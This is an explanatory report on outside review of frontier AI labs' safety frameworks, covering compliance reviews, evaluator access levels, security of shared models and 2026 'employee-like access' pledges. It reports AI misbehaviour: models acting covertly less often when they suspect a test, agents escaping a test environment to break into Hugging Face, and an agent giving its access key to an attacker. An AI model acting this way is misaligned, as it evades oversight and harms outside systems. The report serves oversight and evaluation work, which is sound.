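# Independent review of AI labs' own safety rules: access, funding, conflicts of interest and fair application

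## What are labs' own safety rules, and what is there to check?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write most of the safety rules they work under. Each publishes a safety framework that lists the dangers it tests its models for, the level of ability at which each danger becomes serious, and the steps it will take when a model reaches that level. The same company then runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether it has followed its framework. In an independent review, someone outside the company checks those tests and judgments.

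Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At first, little but reputation held a lab to its framework. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to publish a framework and to "comply with" it, in a clause quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Breaking a rule can therefore now be a legal matter in California, although the developer still writes the rule.

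### What a framework contains

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025. All of them describe protections for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of revising the document. Nine set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make severe harm much more likely. The usual ones are helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research itself. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen. Only eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, rather than just not release it.

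OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two thresholds in each area of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

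Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level.

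On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

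The threshold evidently had some effect, but the rule was to "halt further development", and some Astra training continued under the new controls. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether the controls it introduced that month amount to the missing Critical standard, and on whether "cannot rule out" means the same as "reached". The text allows more than one interpretation, and OpenAI interpreted it itself.

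### How a risk report differs

A framework is a lab's general promise about future models. A risk report is the lab's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from particular models is acceptable as of a particular date.

Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers the company considered, the test results, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must also approve when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

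Risk reports carry more weight than they would have a few years ago. Anthropic's earlier framework tied each threshold to safeguards that the company would put in place whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote it to separate the steps it will take on its own from those it only recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if a careful lab stops alone, the least careful labs may set the pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. Both points can be right. Reviewers now have fewer fixed commitments to check and more of the lab's reasoning to assess, and the lab can change the commitments.

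### Three different questions

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the lab follows its safety framework. In an adequacy review, the outsider assesses whether following the framework exactly would keep the risk acceptably low. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and covers only compliance. A simpler task is to check whether the lab's factual claims are true, such as whether the model got the score the lab reported and whether a filter blocks what the lab says it blocks.

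Suppose a lab has this rule. Before release, staff give every model 200 written questions about handling dangerous viruses. If a model gets more than 60% right, the lab must install filters before releasing it. The newest model gets 55%, and the lab releases it without filters.

A compliance reviewer asks for the dated test log, confirms that staff tested the same model that customers received, finds a score below the limit, and passes the lab. A reviewer of factual claims runs the test again. If the score is still 55%, the lab's claim holds. But the score might be 72% when the reviewer lets the model reason step by step before answering. In that case, the lab was wrong about what its model can do, though nobody broke the rule, because it doesn't specify how to ask the questions.

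An adequacy reviewer could accept the 55% and still find the lab's rule inadequate, because written questions measure book knowledge. If novices are stopped mainly by not knowing why an experiment went wrong, a model might be excellent at explaining that and still get half the questions wrong. The lab would then have followed its rule exactly and released a dangerous model with no filters.

Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates lists lapses that the company found in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Both departed from the rules, but the short delay hardly matters, while weak testing can hide the ability the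 lab is looking for. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval to six months, on the ground that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but a review that checked only compliance would not establish whether it is.

Vague wording undermines both kinds of review. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns "meaningful" help to novices in making known threats. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from a blog that tracks labs' safety practices, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Until OpenAI specifies which it means, no reviewer can judge whether the threshold is in the right place or whether a model has crossed it.

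Anthropic now promises an outside compliance review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its framework requires outside review of a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

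### The case for compliance reviews, and what they cost

Homewood and colleagues note that almost nobody except the people who carry out a framework knows whether they are keeping to it. The uninformed include the public, governments, the lab's own board and most of its staff. An outside review would inform all of them and would probably improve behaviour too. In studies of ordinary companies, employees did better work when they expected an audit, and some told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. These studies come from accounting and similar fields, so they make the same effects plausible at AI labs but don't test for them there. Reviews could also help between competitors. Some labs define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already released, so proof that a rival is keeping its rules removes one excuse for relaxing their own.

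Independent review has several drawbacks. A reviewer who sees security arrangements can leak them; Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents that third parties of various kinds caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Labs have to pay fees and spend managers' and lawyers' time, and part of this expense is fixed whatever the size of the review, so it weighs most on small companies. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, their pay depends on the product, or they do not know what their confidentiality agreements allow. A reviewer may also reach the wrong conclusion. The most worrying error is certifying a lab that has broken its rules, because auditors like to keep large clients.

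Other industries handle most of these problems with logs of every file a reviewer opens, supervised reading rooms, anonymous interviews, and a ban on the reviewer selling the client anything else. The hardest problem to fix is a vague commitment combined with a reviewer who wants to be rehired next year, because if a commitment is vague enough, the reviewer can nearly always interpret it so that the client complied. Homewood and colleagues recommend that labs replace vague wording with if-then commitments, which state a condition and the action it triggers.

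They also describe reviews of different sizes. In the smallest, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the lab announces that a review took place but takes no further action. In the largest, accountants and technical experts examine internal systems every year, and the lab publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A lab could truthfully call either one a third-party compliance review.

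### What the labs have in mind

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, takes a more limited view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It gives outsiders three jobs. They can confirm the lab's work by re-running its tests, examining its methods, or checking its reasoning from results to conclusion. They can test the model with their own methods, including attempts to defeat its safeguards. Or they can provide expertise that the lab lacks, which makes them closer to contractors than to reviewers.

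Outside reviewers confirm and independently probe mainly the factual claims, and the Forum's advice on the details is good. It suggests repeating tests whose results fall just short of a threshold, and it concedes that documents show how a safeguard was designed to work, not how it performs under stress. However, under the Forum's approach, outside reviews "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve reviewers, who receive only the minimum information necessary. Reviewers may inform the decision to release a model but have no power over it. Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* similarly states that the company involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

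The Forum fairly points out that a lab's own staff know its systems best and that few outside organisations can do the work, but neither fact justifies letting the lab decide how closely outsiders examine it.

### Who the reviewers are

The best-known reviewers are small specialist evaluators, most of them nonprofits. METR studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its real goals. SecureBio tests models for knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Transluce is an AI research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the evaluators' industry group. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports an estimate that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

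Commercial firms are the main alternative. Homewood and colleagues rated the candidates in May 2025 as follows, where "Big Four" means the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluators (METR, Apollo Research) | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
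| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. By their account, the organisations that understood frontier models had never done a compliance review, and professional compliance reviewers knew little about frontier models. This is the reason for the suggestion that an accounting firm and an evaluator work together.

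The table leaves out government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which also test models. Governments have an advantage when a test involves classified knowledge, which is why OpenAI plans to consult the US government on nuclear risks.

### From model tests to pledges

Outside review began with short tests of single models and only later reached the companies' conduct.

- First half of 2023: METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release.
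- 2024, a picture that is now history: outsiders rarely saw unreleased models, and METR seems to have had no special access between its 2023 tests and that spring. Google DeepMind let outside groups query a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, and they could switch off its safety filters, but this was black-box access, with no view of the model's internal computations. In May sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.
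- May 2025: Homewood and colleagues could name two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews.
- February 2026: Anthropic introduced risk reports, with outside review of them as a stated aim.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) recounts. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model and SecureBio got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted puts the time often needed at 20 or more, NPR reports.
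- September 2026: Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, and executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

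## How much must a reviewer see, and how can secrets be kept safe?

SecureBio had four business days with Astra, but time is only one of the things a lab can restrict. Another reviewer might have months but see only the model's answers, or might study one model closely without learning that the lab's staff already use a more capable one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the organisation itself, including its decisions, incidents and the models it uses internally.

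### What each kind of access adds

A lab that grants only black-box access, which lets reviewers query a model but not inspect its internals, can still make those queries more informative. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse dangerous requests, and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. It can also show the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. Without such help, a reviewer who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its training or filters blocked the answer.

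Grey-box access gives reviewers a partial view of the model's internals and some power to change the model. They may see log-probabilities, for example, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of its answer. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning first picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the answers would need about 900 repeats to estimate that figure to within three percentage points, but one query is enough with log-probabilities. Grey-box reviewers may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

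White-box access lets a reviewer see the activations, which are the numbers passing through the network, and the gradients, which measure how small changes would alter the output. The reviewer can then calculate which changes push the model towards harmful behaviour instead of guessing at prompts, as a black-box reviewer must. According to Charnock and colleagues, these methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning the model does not reveal.

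Labs can also give reviewers more or less information about the model. At the minimal level, a lab says only whether its own test results conflict with the reviewer's, as OpenAI once did for METR. A more forthcoming lab describes its methods and sample sizes, and the most forthcoming lab hands over full reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues grade information on training data, deployment settings and safeguards in the same way. For training data, the levels range from a list of excluded topics to a detailed breakdown that the reviewer can query.

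Brundage and colleagues explain why the organisation matters as well. A reviewer can be right about the model on the table and wrong about the company:

- The lab may run a riskier model internally, or sell a customised version with weaker safeguards.
- Someone may change a filter or add a tool after the review, so that the product no longer matches what the reviewer tested.
- Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a chatbot that refuses harmful requests becomes one component of an automated system.
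- The public product may be well defended while the servers that store the model's weights are not.

To catch these problems, reviewers need decision logs, incident reports, staff interviews and records of computing power. The computing records matter because even an undisclosed training run must use chips. Some of this access already exists. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluator examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026 and received non-public information about how the companies used them.

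The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In one to three weeks, a team can run the tests it already has and find obvious problems, but it usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. During a long review, however, the lab may keep changing the model and release something different from what the reviewer saw.

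More of one kind of access can only partly make up for less of another. When time is short, log-probabilities let a reviewer learn more from each query. But a reviewer with complete documentation and no view of the model's internals would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. And a reviewer with only a few days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

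### Three access levels, and what "appropriate" means in Europe

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer could conclude | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, helpful-only and earlier versions, filters on or off; basic facts about training and the lab's tests, and more detail on safeguards; at least 20 business days | Ordinary questioning did or did not turn up dangerous abilities and obvious holes in the safeguards | Abilities that only fine-tuning brings out; backdoors; flaws in how the lab ran its own tests |
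| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses; the lab's test methods; at least 20 business days | How capable the model might become if someone retrained it, and where the filters fail | Behaviour that shows only in the internals, such as deliberate underperformance; errors in test records the lab only described |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, the filters themselves; full test reports, details of the training data, rules on staff access; more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's abilities, checked against the lab's raw records | Other models, and how the company makes its decisions |

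The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. It allows three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. AL1 counts as best practice because labs already gave outsiders black-box access before release. AL2 counts as the state of the art because various labs had at some time offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities or detailed information on filters. AL3 counts as innovative because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The researchers caution that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance with the Code.

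This is a reasonable reading, but it bases the standard on what labs already do. If all labs gave reviewers less access, "best practice" would get worse too. The levels are also somewhat inconsistent. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 reviewers have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet set the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the result. But someone has to judge the size of the jump before the review starts, and at present the lab does this. AL2 seems a better default for any major release. They think it is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks.

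### Four levels of assurance about a company

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues instead measure how far outsiders can rely on a conclusion about the company as a whole. The researchers stress that the cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What the reviewer would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, a few internal documents, signed statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
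| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | The reviewer reproduced the lab's tests, and the lab followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
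| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mostly in how much the reviewer takes on trust. At AAL-1, reviewers accept most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can detect most concealment if their monitoring works and at least one of them is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for situations where even those conditions are too much to assume, such as a treaty between the United States and China.

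A meaningful compliance review needs roughly AAL-2, the first level at which the reviewer compares the written procedure with what staff actually did. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

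The two scales don't correspond, so a reviewer could have AL3 access to one model and still be unable to say much about the company. Definitions of the access levels also differ. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1. A lab that announces "AL2 access" therefore hasn't told the public much unless it also lists what it gave the reviewer.

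### Why questions alone are losing value

Black-box testing has always left gaps because nobody can try every possible prompt. A newer problem is that some models can recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, makes this its main argument for letting outsiders see models' internals.

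In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the chain of thought of the model o3 and measured how often the model then took covert actions. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So suspecting a test made the model less likely to act covertly. A reviewer with ordinary black-box access could not have run the experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning midway.

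Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't solve the problem either. When Anthropic studied Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, while measurements of its activations suggested it was aware of being tested in 6.5%. An outsider who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases of apparent awareness.

These results make good behaviour in a black-box test weaker evidence of safety, and labs cite that evidence when they want to release a model. The problem is worst in tests of how a model chooses to act. It affects tests of knowledge mainly if the model deliberately underperforms. A reviewer still learns something when a model does something dangerous in a test, whatever the model took the situation to be.

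Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that test awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The measured rates don't establish this, so the assumption is a precaution. Apollo Research would also be among those given the access it recommends. Still, the case for some white-box access looks strong, because the labs' own researchers already rely on it. For example, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in two of its models and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

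Apollo Research asks for access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. It also proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access the lab's own testers used, unless the lab can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Parity is probably the more durable rule because it covers new techniques without a list that has to be revised. But if a lab's own testers never looked inside the model, parity alone would not require the lab to let outsiders do so.

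### How access can leak secrets

Labs object that every extra permission creates another way for weights and trade secrets to leak, and this objection has some merit. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Leaks can also be less obvious. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and a reviewer who works for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

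Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven such dangers: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the lab built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate access that lets reviewers change a model's internals as the riskiest. Read-only access to the internals still carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Querying is among the least risky, but someone who sends enough queries can train an imitation of the model on the answers.

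The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Most of their real cases involve ordinary customers, criminals, contractors or employees. Only one, LLaMA, is a clear case of a model leaking after its developer gave it to outside researchers. These cases are weak evidence that evaluators leak secrets, though until recently few evaluators had much to leak.

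METR's experience is more directly relevant. METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier that year. The first began in March, when a researcher put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the application silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an AI agent running there for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models.

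METR was slow to notice because its own tests use many credits and often produce error messages. The developer had also donated the credits, so no bill arrived and the key had no spending limit. But the researcher had no access to sensitive material, and METR found no sign that the attacker accessed anything beyond the one key.

The incident in May came closer to exposing the labs' secrets. METR learned from a tip-off that it was being targeted by hackers, who apparently wanted money and perhaps access to frontier models. They probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but someone had included sensitive model data by mistake. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed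 that part of the system in passing, but METR believes they didn't find the flaw or reach the data.

METR sorts its data into four grades, from published results to highly sensitive material such as details of a model's architecture, and keeps the top two behind internal barriers. The barriers worked in March but failed in May because the data was in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased monitoring. These were ordinary mistakes at a small organisation, and they are a good reason to leave the most valuable material with the lab wherever possible.

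### Ways to look without taking anything away

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers examine confidential material on the company's premises. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site evaluation but judged it unfeasible at the time. It was happening by the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying a hacking incident. Companies planning a merger similarly let a small "clean team" read confidential files in an isolated room, and keep its members away from decisions where that knowledge would give them an advantage.

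Graded permissions limit what each reviewer can reach, on site or remotely. The lab issues an account that opens only the systems the task requires, records what the reviewer does, and expires on a set date. For remote work, the lab can keep the model on its own servers and let the reviewer run certain grey-box or white-box tests through a controlled connection. These are standard security methods, and labs have used versions of them to give outsiders access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities. As of May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for this access, and labs were still deciding case by case.

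These controls can also get in the way of the review. Hurel and colleagues want developers to examine the pattern of an evaluator's queries for signs of copying, but Brundage and colleagues want a testing environment that the lab cannot observe, because a lab that sees the questions can prepare its next model for them. When the work is split among reviewers who each see one part, nobody may notice that two harmless findings add up to a serious one unless a lead reviewer puts the parts together.

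Confidential computing offers a way out of the dispute over queries. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a review that works roughly like this:

1. The lab or the reviewer rents a machine whose chips encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The keys never leave the hardware.
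2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks this against the software it agreed to.
3. If the fingerprints match, the lab sends in its encrypted model and the reviewer sends in encrypted test questions.
4. Both sides approve the code for the test. They can hide parts of it from each other, as long as the hidden parts use only functions that cannot send data out.
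5. The machine runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used only GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of test data. In the new pilot, AVERI put unpublished questions on weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions. The researchers believe this was the first time one organisation's secret test had been run on another's proprietary frontier-class model with both sides protected. They now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost.

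The protection was incomplete. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would stay closed to inspection. The scheme also depends on the cloud provider not colluding with the chip maker. In this case the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and whose services verified the fingerprints. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many machines working together. Most importantly, the pilot protected a set of questions and answers but did not let the reviewers see the model's internals.

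*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a design that would add that view. It places a standard interface between the reviewer and the model inside the enclave. The reviewer could ask, for instance, whether the activations differ between test questions and realistic ones, and the interface would return the analysis but not the model's weights. According to the abstract, the underlying confidential-computing technology is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. The design offers three setups, depending on whom the participants trust.

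The last part of the design is a check on everything that leaves, because a long series of innocent-looking results could add up to a copy of the model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or a terabyte in total. If no more than a gigabyte may leave during the review, a thief could get at most a thousandth of the model. A size limit protects much less well against the leak of a trade secret that fits into one sentence, such as an unusual training method. To prevent that, somebody has to read what goes out, and if the lab reads it, the lab sees the findings first.

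On-site work and graded permissions are in use, confidential computing has reached the pilot stage, and the interface with its exit check is still a proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes wide agreement among academics that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but also a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place.

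Better technology will narrow that gap for models and data. It does little to help reviewers examine the organisation, because an enclave can't show why managers overruled a warning or whether staff felt able to object. To find that out, reviewers have to read internal messages and talk to people. Brundage and colleagues call this the low-tech pathway, in which the company treats reviewers as trusted insiders and protects its secrets with monitored laptops, secure rooms and confidentiality agreements that already exist.

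## What does employee-like access mean in practice?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside reviewers "employee-like access". The phrase most naturally means nearly the same access to internal systems, documents, premises and staff as the lab's own risk staff have. About a month later, Anthropic gave something like this to six people from METR. OpenAI announced four narrower pilots in November, and one participating group says its access isn't employee-like.

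### Where the idea came from

AI safety researchers discussed similar arrangements on internet forums for about two years before the pledges. In 2024 a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research worked as a contractor at Anthropic to use its models as an employee could. The project tested whether scheming could arise fairly naturally in Claude 3 Opus, and the extra access allowed simpler and better experiments.

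The researcher recommended the arrangement to other labs, arguing that outsiders could do work that needs deep access without joining the company, and that those who worked on safety frameworks might eventually become third-party evaluators. Others on the forum doubted that such people would be independent, since a contractor who hopes for more access has a reason not to criticise the lab. Anthropic's communications team had seen the recommendation before it went out, which lends some support to this concern.

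The contractor's job was to study models, not to inspect the company. In a similar discussion, METR raised the possibility of having an embedded employee observe a lab's processes, which it listed among the less laborious kinds of review. It thought the labs' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity.

By mid-2026 the forum argument had widened to giving outsiders in general the same access as insiders. Supporters expected labs to keep their best models in-house for longer, and guessed that public models would trail them by three to six months. They worried less about audits than about outside safety research. If each new model speeds up research more than the last, a researcher using a six-month-old model falls further and further behind the labs. High prices, usage limits and a lack of fine-tuning could widen the gap, as could filters that block public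 users' questions but may not apply to a lab's own staff.

Equal access to models would help outsiders do research, but it wouldn't tell them whether a lab keeps its own rules.

### The pledges of 12 September

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cited this incident when he proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors.

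A company that slows down will want to know that its competitors are doing the same. Amodei's first step was therefore for every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would have three jobs:

- verify that the lab keeps its safety practices and commitments;
- report incidents;
- help assess the alignment of the training process as well as the finished models.

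Amodei committed Anthropic to this step regardless of what other companies did, and called on governments to require them to take it too. On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

Evaluators had technical reasons to want employee-like access. Until recently, they usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. OpenAI had given some of them earlier versions, but still for pre-launch testing of the model's capabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor.

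Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It is a weaker promise, because a lab could probably meet its pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator by arranging an ordinary test.

Neither chief executive spelled out the terms, but nine days later GovAI published a fairly detailed proposal, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommends that labs start with assessments of how they monitor AI agents used inside the company, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

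### Anthropic opens its systems to METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

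CNA reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch article, instead says Anthropic may remove these three kinds of information from METR's publications. That would be a much milder restriction, because METR could still read the material and take it into account.

Excluding customer data is easy to defend on privacy grounds, although it could make misuse of the public product harder to study. Excluding architecture is harder to defend because, although a model's design is among a lab's most valuable secrets, it also affects how much of the model's reasoning appears as readable text, and therefore how well anyone can monitor it. If METR can't see the design, it will have to judge from the model's behaviour how well it can be monitored, or take Anthropic's word for it.

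METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations of agreed subjects | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact | No evaluator named in press reports |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

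SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Accenture's case shows how loosely companies can use the phrase "employee-like access". In September Anthropic said that Accenture's evaluators would have it, but by mid-October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early and more limited. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, may still get the promised access, but an announcement that reviewers will be "embedded" is little guide to what they will be able to see.

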